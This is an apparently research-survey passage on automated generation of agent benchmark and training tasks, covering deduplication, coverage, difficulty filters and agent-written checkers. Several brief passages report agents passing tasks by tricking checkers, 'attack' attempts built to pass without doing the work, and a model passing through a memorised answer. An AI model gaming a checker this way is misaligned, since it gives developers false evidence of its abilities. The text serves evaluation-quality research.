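4. An agent attempts the task with a hint: the correct tool calls in shuffled order, with some details missing. If it fails, the pipeline writes the task again.
5. Another model makes the task harder by giving the customer vaguer or mistaken requests and adding misleading records, such as a suitable flight with no seats left.

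For the airline tasks, the language model judged 86.7% of the trained model's sequences plausible, against 6.7% when the pipeline picked tools at random. The hinted attempt was a strict test of solvability. When Keren and colleagues tried it on existing tasks whose faults were already known, at least 97% of the tasks it passed were valid, but it also rejected a quarter of the valid airline tasks and 17% of the valid retail ones. The trial included only 17 invalid tasks, so the 97% figure is less certain than it looks.

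Starting from solutions limits what a proposer can ask for. No tool call or stored value defines success for making a chart clearer or an email more tactful, so those requests never arise. Keren and colleagues reply that writing the request first is narrow too, because task authors choose scenarios without exploring the possible combinations of tools. Their tasks raised the proportion of distinct tool combinations by up to 111% over the original benchmark, partly because the pipeline selects sequences that differ from one another. A comparison with plain prompting is more informative. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, wrote 100 airline sequences, of which 56 were distinct, while TASTE produced 68 distinct ones at the same lengths. Nobody checked how plausible the sequences in that comparison were.

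TASTE therefore covers more of what the existing tools can do, but nothing beyond that. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for a compromise. They made 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, mainly for testing, though developers can also train on them. For each application, an agent first writes small programs that read its internal state, such as a browser's bookmarks or the contents of a spreadsheet cell. The proposer then suggests realistic goals without seeing the list of these programs. The pipeline drops ideas that are too simple or that need data it can't easily create. It keeps those whose outcomes an existing program can inspect. If an outcome is inspectable but no program reads it yet, an agent writes one.

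OpenComputer still favors outcomes that software can inspect, but it filters tasks after they are proposed instead of restricting what the proposer can suggest, so developers can see what they are giving up. Wei and colleagues found 17 tasks that their programs could not fully check, and left them out of the benchmark. In the drawing program Draw.io, for example, software can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to tell whether it visibly connects the right two boxes. Seventeen tasks are few compared with 1,000, but they all involve work where layout and appearance matter.

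### Finding near-duplicates

Proposers produce duplicate ideas, so nearly every large pipeline removes them. The usual method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If two texts have the lists *a* and *b*, their cosine similarity is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|). It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Li, Li and colleagues compare every pair of instructions and prune those with a similarity above 0.85.

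Shashidhar and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.9. They keep one question from each group of similar questions and weight it by the group's size, reasoning that models generate more questions about important ideas. But a group may also be large because its fact was easy to turn into a question, and the weights then restore the imbalance that the duplicates caused.

Embeddings compare the wording of tasks rather than the work they require. A task to total the March refunds in one file and one to add up the night-shift overtime in another may have quite different embeddings, though both test filtering and adding. Conversely, a similarity threshold might delete a second refund task that says to leave out refunds the shop later reversed, because its wording is nearly the same even though the work is different.

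Keren and colleagues avoid the first mistake by comparing solutions. They add up the changes needed to turn one tool sequence into another, counting a swap between two tools with a similar function as 0.33, a swap between two of the same general type as 0.66, and any other change as 1. By this measure, the refund and overtime tasks would be identical. But the method can miss the difference between two tasks that use the same tools and need very different reasoning.

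To keep training tasks out of their test set, Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model grade the similarity of pairs of tasks from 1 to 8, and treated 4 or above as an overlap. They checked its grades by hand and found that it flagged some distinct pairs but missed very few overlaps. The most direct way to find similar items is to look for ones that the same models pass and the same models fail, as BenchMaker does to measure behaviour diversity. This requires running many models on every item, and *InfoSynth* (2026) describes measures based on model performance as accurate but expensive.

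### Missing tasks and unrealistic ones

Removing duplicates doesn't reveal which tasks are missing. Truong, Johnson and colleagues measured duplicate and missing tasks separately in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026). They generated prompts for a test of chatbots that help social workers in US schools think of questions to ask teachers. One method gave the model that wrote the prompts a two-sentence description and some example prompts. The other added a form, completed with the social workers' help, that listed the people involved, what a worker might observe and how they might interpret it.

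Truong and colleagues defined coverage as, roughly, the share of all combinations of these factors that had enough prompts. A good test need not reach 1, because some combinations may hardly ever occur. With 100 prompts, coverage was 0.16 for the short description and 0.23 for the form. But an embedding-based measure of diversity showed no difference between the methods, even though the short description had produced no prompts about a child's "brainstate", an idea that these social workers learn in training and use constantly. Adding example prompts to the form lowered coverage by 3.44% on average, perhaps because the model stayed close to the examples.

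The same study found a kind of unrealistic request that a validator could easily miss. The social workers recognised nearly all the situations, including one in which a teacher didn't help a child open a snack bag. But they wouldn't have asked a chatbot about an isolated incident like that, and one said that a situation needing immediate action should never go to a chatbot. A reviewer who asks only whether the event could happen will pass such an item, so it would be better to ask whether anyone would bring it to the system under test.

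A description of the intended users, one of the shortest fields in the form, raised the automatic score for realistic content by about 12% on average. That score measures closeness to a small set of prompts from the experts, so it can miss realistic content that the set doesn't cover. Truong and colleagues' automatic measure of writing style also did not detect a strong preference among the six social workers they interviewed. Both limitations are reasons to show a sample of proposals to the people whose work the test is meant to represent.

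Other gaps appear after the proposer has finished, when filters skew the mix of tasks. Wei and colleagues regularly review each application's tasks for missing or repetitive work, to prevent what they call "coverage collapse". They give priority to gaps that software can reliably check, so those that are hardest to check are likely to stay open longest. Keeping only successful runs has a similar effect. In the training data behind *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), the generated tasks were spread fairly evenly over several categories, but relatively few involved more than one app. This filter reduced their share further, because the agent also found those tasks harder. A team can detect this by comparing the mix of tasks before and after each filter, as long as it tracks the number of apps per task, since a breakdown by category alone would not have shown the problem here.

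### When sound items give a misleading score

Suppose that a bookkeeping test has 100 items, all sound. Eighty involve calculating a total and 20 involve reconciling two ledgers, because totals are easier to propose and to check. In the job itself, the two tasks are equally common. Model A passes 95% of the totals and 40% of the reconciliations, and model B passes 85% and 70%. A scores 84 on the test and B scores 82. If the test had the same mix of tasks as the job, A would score 67.5 and B would score 77.5. The test therefore ranks the wrong model first, and checking the items individually would not reveal why.

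Overall agreement with an established test is only partial evidence that a generated test works. Shashidhar and colleagues used Wikipedia pages to generate new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a well-known test of academic knowledge. When they averaged each model's scores over the subjects, the models ranked in the same order on both tests, and the scores had a correlation of 0.96. For individual subjects, the correlation was only 0.38. A developer could reasonably use the new test to choose a generally strong model, but not to choose one for a single subject such as anatomy.

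A validator can catch some of these problems if it sees the plan for the test as well as the item. *AutoBencher* shows two randomly drawn questions under the topic "Probability of two dependent events". One asks for the chance of rolling a 1 on a die and then getting tails on a coin, and the other involves picking numbers from two separate sets. The events in both questions are independent, so a model could get full marks without knowing how to handle dependent events. A validator that saw only the questions and their answers would have no reason to object, because the answers are correct.

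The proportions are harder to fix, because developers have to know what the real work consists of. If they do, they can set quotas for the proposer or weight the scores to match. Otherwise, reporting separate scores for totals and reconciliations would at least let readers see that model A's lead depends on the mix.

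## The executor: what trial runs show about solvability and difficulty

A proposal such as "total the March refunds" becomes an item only after the executor has built the ledger and established that the task can be done. The executor has three distinct jobs, which pipelines often combine: building the environment, solving the task using only public information, and attempting it repeatedly to estimate its difficulty. Public information means the instruction, visible files and tools that the target model will have.

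| Job | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Building the environment | The software installs and the files load | The item isn't usable yet, though the idea may be sound |
| Solving from public information | At least one route leads from the instruction to a pass | Either the item has a fault or the solver is too weak |
| Repeated attempts | Roughly how often one model passes, in one scaffold and with one time limit | If no attempt passes, the item may be hard or impossible |

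### Building the environment

A successful build is weak evidence that a task will pass validation. *FACET* (2026) describes a pipeline that generated command-line tasks from 7,852 initial ideas. After repairs, 95.7% of the environments built successfully, but only 38.4% of the tasks that went on to validation passed the first time. Further repairs raised the pass rate to 81.6%.

Builders usually also run the reference solution, and some submit an empty attempt to confirm that the checker rejects it. Both checks take little effort and are worth doing, but a reference solution can pass without showing that the task is possible. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) warns against solutions that just state the answer, such as one for an encryption task that already contains the key. In the refund example, a reference script that wrote 1284.50 to total.txt without opening the spreadsheet would pass even if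 the ledger had no rows for March.

### Solving the task from public information

The builder may know things that the instruction leaves out, so a better test of solvability is to have an agent do the task with only what the target model will see. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks in operations research, the mathematics of planning such things as delivery routes and staff rosters. An agent explores the drafted environment, writes the checker, solves the task using only public information, and runs the checker on its answer. If the answer fails, the team works out whether the fault lies in the solution, instruction, data, checker or task design, then revises that part and repeats the process until the item has a valid reference solution and a reliable checker. People then review the whole item for problems such as leaks and shortcuts. The finished test has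 107 items, each with its checker and reference solution in folders that the solving agent can't open.

Having one agent both write the checker and solve the task is a weakness, because an agent that has just written a checker for total.txt will save its answer as total.txt, even if the instruction says only "in a file". *HERA* (2026) avoids this by giving the task to a separate solver, which starts in a fresh copy of the environment with the instruction and the tool descriptions. It writes the checking rules before the solver starts, so it can't fit them to the solver's answer. It then replays the successful run from the beginning and tests the checker on wrong and incomplete outcomes. The separate solver can also be a person. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) kept a repaired instruction only if a second engineer, working from the text alone, passed the hidden tests.

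A pass in such a trial doesn't prove that the item is sound, because the checker may accept wrong solutions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks drawn from real changes to open-source code. Of 1,854 different solutions that had passed the tests, all for tasks that had survived the rest of the audit, at least 26.1% were wrong because they broke something that had worked before. The true share is probably higher, since Zhang and colleagues counted a solution as wrong only if two models judged it incorrect and running the code demonstrated the damage. Between 19% and 36% of passing solutions were wrong at each level of difficulty, so a solve rate gives little warning of the problem.

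A solver can also pass an unfair item because it has memorized the answer. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them involved the web framework Django, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django. A validator that treated this pass as proof that the instruction was fair would have accepted a flawed item.

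### What repeated attempts measure

One attempt provides little evidence about difficulty, and a handful is less informative than it may seem. If a model's true solve rate on an item is 20%, it will fail six times in a row with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%. That probability doesn't fall below 5% until 14 consecutive failures. Six failures out of six are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any solve rate up to about 39%.

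ORAgentBench shows the same effect in real attempts. Li, Cai and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro three times on every item. Of the 34 items they had classed as hard, it passed an average of 13.7% per run, 32.4% at least once and 2.9% all three times. A pipeline that ran each item once and labelled the failures "unsolved" would have mislabelled several that the same model could solve.

More attempts reduce the sampling error in a solve rate but don't show why the agent failed. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) studied the production records of Terminal-Bench 3, including 555 proposed tasks that were never added to the benchmark. A language model read the review discussions and assigned each rejection a main reason. Tasks rejected as too easy had an average solve rate of 64%. Tasks with ambiguous or incomplete instructions averaged 17%, and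 those with broken or unpredictable environments averaged 18%. Many sound but difficult tasks have solve rates in the same range. Tasks whose checkers an agent could trick averaged 41%, which looks like moderate difficulty.

### Why keeping hard items concentrates flawed ones

Developers often want a test that current models mostly fail, so they discard the items that a model passes in a trial run. This removes a much larger share of the sound items than of the impossible ones. The following numbers are invented to show the size of the effect.

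Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 items, of which 100 are flawed. A trial run passes 80% of the sound items and 5% of the flawed ones. The developer keeps only the failures and sends them to a validator, which removes 70% of the flawed items and 10% of the sound ones.

| Items (invented numbers) | Sound | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Items that failed the trial run | 180 | 95 | 34.5% |
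| Those items after the validator | 162 | 28.5 | 15.0% |
| All items after the validator, with no difficulty filter | 810 | 30 | 3.6% |

When the developer first selects for difficulty, the same validator leaves about four times the proportion of flawed items. At the start, the odds that an item is flawed are 100 to 900, or 0.111. Flawed items fail the trial 95% of the time and sound ones 20% of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Passing the validator multiplies them by 0.30/0.90, or one third. The resulting odds are 0.176, equivalent to the 15.0% in the table. The order of the filters makes no difference. The calculation assumes that the validator works as well on difficult items as on easy ones. That is probably generous, since difficult items tend to have more requirements to check.

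The effect becomes stronger as the solver improves. If the trial run passed 95% of the sound items, only 45 of them would remain alongside the 95 flawed ones, and 67.9% of the "hard" items would be flawed. After the validator, the share would still be 41.3%. A weaker solver concentrates the flawed items less because it also fails many sound ones. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which describes a large collection of coding tasks for training, gives real pass rates. On tasks labelled as cleanly solvable, a Gemini model and GLM-4.7 each passed 34% at least once in three tries. On tasks with diagnosed faults, they passed 4% and 6%. With rates of 34% and 5%, the share of flawed items in the invented example would rise only from 10% to 13.8%.

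All of this applies to flaws that make an item harder to pass. A lax checker makes an item easier to pass, so a filter that keeps items the executor fails will tend to remove items with lax checkers.

### What audits of hard items have found

OpenAI's February 2026 audit examined items of the kind this calculation concerns, the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description didn't mention. One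 description reported a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The audit is relevant to how problems are selected, not to how often agents write flawed ones, because people wrote these problems and their tests. Reviewers had already screened the whole set in 2024, yet most of the problems that a strong model found difficult were still faulty. The calculation predicts that flaws will be concentrated among difficult problems, but the audit can't confirm this because OpenAI did not review a comparison group of problems that o3 solved reliably. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the set would be flawed, and the flaws would be heavily concentrated among the difficult problems. If the other problems were faulty at the same rate as the audited ones, there would be no concentration.

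Zhang and colleagues make the missing comparison, though for training tasks and with a much smaller model. This smaller model attempted each SWE-Gym task eight times. Separately, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol looked for tests that might reject a correct fix, without seeing the solve rates. When either suspected a test, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the problem description and ran the tests on them. A task counted as flawed only if its tests rejected a fix that at least one of the models considered reasonable, and the description could not be repaired during the audit.

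In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the small model never solved were judged flawed, against 20% of those it sometimes solved. Some of these verdicts will be wrong. When two of the researchers reviewed 45 suspect requirements without seeing the verdicts, they agreed on 33. But the gap remained large when Zhang and colleagues counted only flaws that both models confirmed (68% against 13%), and when they used labels people assigned in an earlier study (61% against 21%).

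Extra attempts helped separate hard tasks from impossible ones. Zhang and colleagues gave the never-solved tasks 16 more attempts with a larger budget. Of the tasks that stayed unsolved, 79.2% were flawed, compared with 34.4% of those the model now solved at least once. Repairing tasks provided more direct evidence. The model failed one task in all eight attempts, but solved it in seven of eight after the task gained a sentence stating a missing requirement. A difficulty filter would have classed the unrepaired task among the hardest.

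In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) found the same pattern in another collection of coding tasks. Low-quality tasks were much more common among those the team's model never solved than among those it solved often.

### AutoDataBench: writing a task of a chosen difficulty

Instead of selecting for failure, a developer can ask an agent to write tasks of moderate difficulty. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this. The tasks are for training, so they should suit the model that will practise on them, DeepSeek V4 Pro (the trainee). The test starts from 24 existing tasks in command-line work, scientific computing and office automation.

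1. The trainee attempts an existing task six times.
2. An analyst, Claude Opus 5, reads the records and lists the decisions that the trainee got wrong or could easily have got wrong, such as how to choose between two conflicting sources. This list, which has about five entries per task, is a hidden rubric.
3. The author agent, which is the agent under test, sees the existing task and the six records but not the rubric. It has 45 minutes to write a new task with its own environment, reference solution and checker. It may run the reference solution and try drafts on the trainee, but it may not call any other model.
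4. The trainee attempts the new task six times, and the new task's checker marks the results.
5. A judge, also Claude Opus 5, looks for eight disqualifying defects, including a checker that doesn't check the answer, an unsolvable task, and a copy of the original with the names changed. It then reads the new attempts to see which decisions on the rubric the trainee actually faced.

The score is the product of three terms, so a failure on any of them makes it zero:

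score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 1 if the task has none of the defects and 0 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if the trainee passes between one and four of its six attempts and 0 otherwise. This term depends only on running the task, so no model judges it. Quality is the number of rubric decisions the task covers divided by 60% of the number on the list (rounded up), capped at 1. A task that covers three decisions out of five therefore gets a quality score of 1. Luo and colleagues didn't require full coverage because, in an early trial, every task that achieved it was a copy of the original.

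The five author agents scored poorly. Kimi K3 had the highest average, 0.184 out of 1. Scores were low mainly because only 14.6% to 25.0% of each agent's tasks fell in the required difficulty range. Those tasks generally covered the rubric well, with average quality between 0.70 and 0.97 once defective tasks were removed. So the agents could identify what the trainee found difficult but could not control how difficult they made the tasks. Some of the misses must be bad luck, since a task with a true solve rate of 20% would score zero for difficulty about a quarter of the time.

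In one of Kimi K3's successes, the original task was to find a customer's email and summarise it in a chat channel, which the trainee had done in all six attempts. The new task was to read a night's worth of alert emails and report which critical incidents were still open, and the trainee solved it twice.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, writing tasks for itself, had the most tasks in the difficulty range and the lowest score. Only five of its 12 tasks in that range passed the gate. The easiest way to match an existing task's difficulty is to write a similar task, and the gate rejects tasks that are too similar.

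Luo and colleagues also read the author agents' work records and found several mistakes that all five agents made, though the researchers did not count how often. Each agent sometimes ran a draft once, made a large change based on that one result, and delivered the new version untested. Each also sometimes added a condition that made the task harder, then spelled it out in the instruction to be fair, which made the task easy again. Item writers face a dilemma here, because leaving a fact out of the instruction lowers the solve rate whether the fact is in the files or nowhere at all.

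More time seemed to help Kimi K3, whose score rose to 0.541 with 180 minutes instead of 45. The cost of a usable task rose only slightly, from $11.88 to $12.62. But the longer runs also used a higher reasoning setting, so Luo and colleagues don't attribute the whole increase in score to time.

### The case for a middle band

Training pipelines commonly keep only tasks with intermediate solve rates. *ProgAgent* (2026) describes one such pipeline. An independent agent first writes its own solution to each task and checks that the instruction, tools and checker agree. DeepSeek V4 Pro then attempts the task eight times at each of four sizes. The pipeline keeps the task only if the solve rate at every size is above 0 and below 0.8. This rule removed 35 of 250 candidates.

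Training tasks need intermediate solve rates because a model learns little from tasks it always passes or always fails. Luo and colleagues argue that only training tasks need them and that test items should be as hard as possible, which was the aim of AutoBencher's search for difficult topics. But tests also benefit from items with intermediate solve rates, because an item that all models pass or all models fail doesn't help to rank them, and at least one pass is some evidence that the item is possible. *SearchArt* (2026), which makes training tasks for search agents, similarly treats one success as showing that a route to the expected answer exists, while a run of failures could mean that the question is too hard, ambiguous or wrong. In the invented example above, only five (0.7%) of the 725 items that passed the trial run are flawed.

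Many flaws make a task unfair without making it impossible. If a test requires a particular wording, for instance, some attempts will use it by chance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the never-solved tasks in their sample with ones that the model sometimes solved, 97 of the 512 tasks were still flawed. Training on this filtered set raised the model's average score on two separate tests by 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the unfiltered set and 3.9 for an audited set of the same size. The results varied between training runs, so the difference between 0.9 and 1.4 means little, but the audit clearly helped more than the filter.

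*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at Meta that applies a pass-rate band to a whole test rather than to each item. An agent assembles coding tests from the company's own past code changes. Each model in a set whose relative strengths are known must pass between 10% and 85% of the tasks, and the stronger models must beat the weaker ones by at least five percentage points. The agent may investigate tasks that every model fails, but it may remove one only if it finds a defect.

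Three engineers reviewed 30 of the resulting tasks and rated six as poor, four of them because the description was unclear or incomplete. They also judged five of the 58 marks they reviewed to be wrong, in each case because the language model doing the marking had failed an attempt for omitting details that the task never mentioned. As Shahidi and colleagues point out, the band can't detect such faults when they lower every model's score by a similar amount. The band can also be met without changing the tasks. For two of the five tests, the strongest model was above the 85% limit until the agent raised the pass mark from 60 to 75 out of 100.

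### When the target model is better than every solver

Selecting items with a middle band of pass rates depends on having a solver about as capable as the target model. Suppose developers want to measure a new model that is stronger than any they can use for trial runs. Items that their best solver passes half the time may be easy for the new model, so the test would be nearly saturated from the start. Items that would challenge the new model are among those the solver never passes, which the filter discards along with the broken ones.

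When a solver is very strong, developers can treat its failures as a sign that a problem is flawed rather than hard. *X-Coder* (2026) used GPT-5, then among the strongest models available, to look for faults in generated programming problems. On 3.1% of the problems, its solution passed fewer than a fifth of the test cases, which the paper treats as a practical sign that a problem may be flawed. That inference is reasonable when the solver is much better than the problems require, but not when the problems are at the limit of what it can do. In *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026), a model failed all three attempts at 38% of 3,560 generated training tasks. The paper calls these potentially challenging problems for future work, but the attempts alone can't show how many of them are solvable.

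If developers use the target model itself as the solver and keep only the items it fails, they will keep some that it failed by chance. Its score will then be unfairly low compared with the scores of models they didn't use to filter the items.

A pipeline can also seek out tasks that solvers fail and rely on a judge to reject bad items. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for tests of scientific data analysis. Several independent attempts provide evidence of difficulty, and a judge reads them to decide whether the question has a well-defined answer. If the task isn't both hard and verifiable, an agent revises it and tries again. Average scores on the resulting tests were 22.4 points lower than on a human-made test in computational biology and 25.5 points lower in materials science. The generated tasks also received higher average ratings for quality. But revising tasks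 until solvers fail puts the same pressure on the judge as the difficulty filter puts on the validator in the invented example. The lower scores are therefore convincing only to the extent that the judge can distinguish a hard question from an ambiguous one.

Records of failed attempts show more than the solve rate does. *Good Benchmarks* recommends comparing where agents fail with what the task's author expected to be difficult. If the refund task was meant to be hard because of reversed refunds, but every agent fails while opening the spreadsheet, the task is hard for the wrong reason. Several agents giving the same wrong answer is another warning sign, since they may all have followed a reasonable reading of the instruction that the checker doesn't accept.

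Lue Chee Lip and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence to assess the 125 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 3 records that no agent had legitimately passed. The reference solution failed in 14 tasks. Attempts at eight others failed mostly because of technical breakdowns, and in one of these, all 18 attempts ended before the agent had done any real work. Four tasks could be passed only by tricking the checker, and 21 lacked enough evidence that a solution existed. The other 78 had a working reference solution and no visible fault. These are only candidates for being genuinely hard, because for 53 of them the evidence of solvability was a single successful run of the task author's own solution.

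## Checkers written by agents: passing right answers and failing wrong ones

A solve rate depends on the checker's verdicts, and in a generated item an agent has usually written the checker too. Marking a task is harder than doing it, because a checker has to accept every correct result, while an agent doing the task only has to produce one. In the refund task, the checker must pass a total.txt that contains either 1284.50 or £1,284.50, whether the sum came from Python or a spreadsheet formula. It must also fail an empty file, the February total and a sum that is a penny out. The agent has to anticipate all these cases because it writes the checker before there are any attempts to mark.

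### How VerifierBench tests checkers

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks from six existing agent benchmarks. The checkers grade the commands an agent issued in 95 tasks, an interaction or the state it left behind (such as a changed database) in 80, and a change to a program in 47. Each model received the instruction and environment that a solving agent would get, but no reference solution. This makes the job harder than in a pipeline such as Cowork-Gym, whose isolated checker writer can see a reference answer.

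The researchers then ran each finished checker on hidden attempts whose correct verdicts they already knew. There were 4,993 attempts in total, 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid. The valid ones were the 222 reference solutions, 840 attempts with cosmetic differences, and 504 that used another implementation or route. The invalid ones were 2,629 ordinary errors, such as a missing step or a slightly wrong value, and 798 attacks, meaning attempts to pass without doing the task.

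The known verdicts had to agree with the checkers published with the original benchmarks, but those checkers can also be wrong. Yin and colleagues therefore audited both the published checkers and their own attempts in six ways.

1. They ran the published checker on every attempt and compared its verdict with the one they had intended.
2. They ran it again from the same starting state and confirmed that the verdict stayed the same.
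3. They traced each recorded verdict to the exact attempt and version of the checker that produced it.
4. They confirmed that no two attempts at a task gave the checker identical information but had opposite labels.
5. They confirmed that the attempts would expose three useless checkers: one that passes everything, one that fails everything, and one that passes only the reference solution.
6. They altered one check at a time in the published checker and confirmed that the verdict on at least one attempt changed.

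The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. It removed 35 of those 37 because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. The audit can't prove that every remaining label is right, because a label and a published checker may share the same mistake.

The score combines two rates. The true positive rate is the percentage of valid attempts that a checker passes, and the true negative rate is the percentage of invalid attempts that it fails. Both are averages over tasks, so each task counts equally.

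score = true positive rate + true negative rate − 100

A perfect set of checkers scores 100. A checker that fails everything scores 0 (0 + 100 − 100), as does one that passes everything. A checker that crashes or returns no verdict gets no credit, so the lowest possible score is −100.

### Strict checkers and lenient judges

Scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1 when all the models used the same scaffold. The table shows the best and worst models overall and the highest and lowest values of each rate.

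| Model writing the checkers | Valid attempts passed | Invalid attempts failed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

Every model's checkers were better at failing invalid attempts (79.2% to 96.3%) than at passing valid ones (21.1% to 70.2%). If a test used GPT-6 Astra's checkers, a target model that did every task correctly would score about 67%, assuming its attempts resembled the valid ones in VerifierBench.

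Checkers wrongly failed valid attempts most often in the kinds of task that agent evaluations rely on most. Averaged over the models, they passed 79.2% of valid attempts when grading commands, but only 40.2% when grading code and 27.7% when grading an interaction or its resulting state. A checker's resistance to attacks is a poor guide to whether it will pass valid attempts. On the state tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers passed none of the attacks, but they passed only 23.0% of the valid attempts.

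Scores rose or fell considerably depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code, the highest of all 36 model and scaffold combinations, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. Reasoning settings also differed between scaffolds and may explain part of the change.

*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group at Carnegie Mellon University, found the same strictness. It compared checkers written by DeepSeek Flash with the same model acting as a judge and inspecting each result afresh. The checkers passed only 77.8% of valid attempts, compared with 98.6% for the judge. But the judge wrongly passed 31.7% of failed attempts, compared with 3.5% for the checkers. Model judges, which developers need to test behaviour with no single correct answer, can therefore be too lenient.

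### Checkers that reject everything

Most false rejections in VerifierBench came from a minority of tasks. Yin and colleagues call a checker "all-reject" if it fails every attempt at its task, valid or not. In detailed records for nine of the models, all-reject checkers produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 checkers were all-reject.

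A difficulty filter would keep an item whose checker rejects every answer, but running a working reference solution would expose the fault, because the checker would reject that too. Running this test on each checker would catch the ones that produce about nine in ten of these false rejections. The models in VerifierBench had no reference solution to run.

One such checker came from a τ²-bench task about a customer's bank card. The agent has to submit a card application and record a closure reason. It may also use a query that looks up the customer's past disputes and changes nothing. To catch agents that made unrelated changes, GPT-6 Astra had its checker reject any tool that wasn't on a list of allowed tools. The list left out the dispute query, which all nine valid attempts used. The checker labelled the query an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" and failed all nine attempts without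 running them.

The list of tools was meant to enforce a real requirement, but it also banned something the task allowed. Yin and colleagues found similar unjustified checks in 16 checkers they selected for close reading. One checker counted the office items in an order by looking for words such as "keyboard" and "chair". Headphones weren't among those words, so it counted two office items instead of the specified three and failed all nine valid attempts. The researchers chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common each mistake is.

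### Why self-tests miss the fault

The models could test their checkers before submitting them, but they had to write the trial attempts themselves. In half of the 16 cases, the self-tests passed because the model's own solution happened to satisfy the unjustified check. For a bug in Django, GPT-6 Astra's checker rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, to prevent tampering with the tests. Its own trial fix edited `query.py`, and the checker correctly passed it. The checker failed all four hidden valid fixes because they edited an ordinary source file named `__init__.py`.

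Running more self-tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Testing invalid attempts wouldn't have helped either, because a bad fix that edits `__init__.py` fails whether or not the rule about file names is justified.

In the other eight cases, including the bank-card checker, the model's tests never showed its checker passing a complete valid attempt. GPT-6 Astra's trial solution for the bank-card task failed because the model had used up its 20 allowed runs in the environment. The solution also left out the dispute query, so it couldn't have exposed the fault even if it had succeeded. The model acknowledged that its testing was incomplete and submitted the checker.

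A checker that passes its self-test can even be worse than one whose self-test never ran. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote two checkers for a task that involved cancelling restaurant bookings, one in Codex and one in the common scaffold. A checker for this task receives the agent's commands both as structured data and as raw text. The Codex version also required the raw text to be in JSON, a standard data format, although the task didn't require this. Its self-test supplied only the structured data, so the test passed. In the common scaffold, a technical fault stopped the self-test from running. On the hidden attempts, the Codex checker accepted none of the seven valid ones, and the untested checker accepted all seven. Both rejected all 20 invalid ones.

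Moving GPT-6 Astra from low to high reasoning effort made little difference to its score, which changed by +0.5 in one scaffold and −1.3 in another. In the common scaffold, it exhausted its allowance of runs on 77 of 127 tasks at high effort, compared with 4 at low effort. A pipeline could set aside some runs for testing the final version of the checker.

### Checkers that copy the reference solution

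A reference solution helps reveal checkers that reject every answer, but the agent can also learn the wrong standard from it. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SpecGuardBench*, using 291 requirements from 13 software projects. They gave each of four coding agents one written requirement at a time, with the project's code and a program that was supposed to meet the requirement. The agent then wrote checks and inputs to run them on. They counted the checks as faithful if they failed a program that broke the requirement and passed every program that met it.

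No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the requirements. The agents' checks also raised false alarms because they treated details of the reference program as requirements, which left each agent's rate of faithful checks 11 to 22 percentage points below its rate of detecting violations. When the reference program itself violated the requirement, the rate of faithful checks fell by another 19 to 31 points, although the agents were instructed to follow the written requirement.

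The study also produces valid alternatives efficiently. A language model splits a specification into separate requirements and, for each one, writes a program that breaks only that requirement. Suppose the refund instruction also said to leave refunds.xlsx unchanged. An attempt that wrote the right total but altered the spreadsheet should fail the check on the spreadsheet and pass the check on the total. One flawed attempt can therefore test whether one check is too lenient and another too strict. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the resulting tasks, and their agreed judgements confirmed the labels for 98%.

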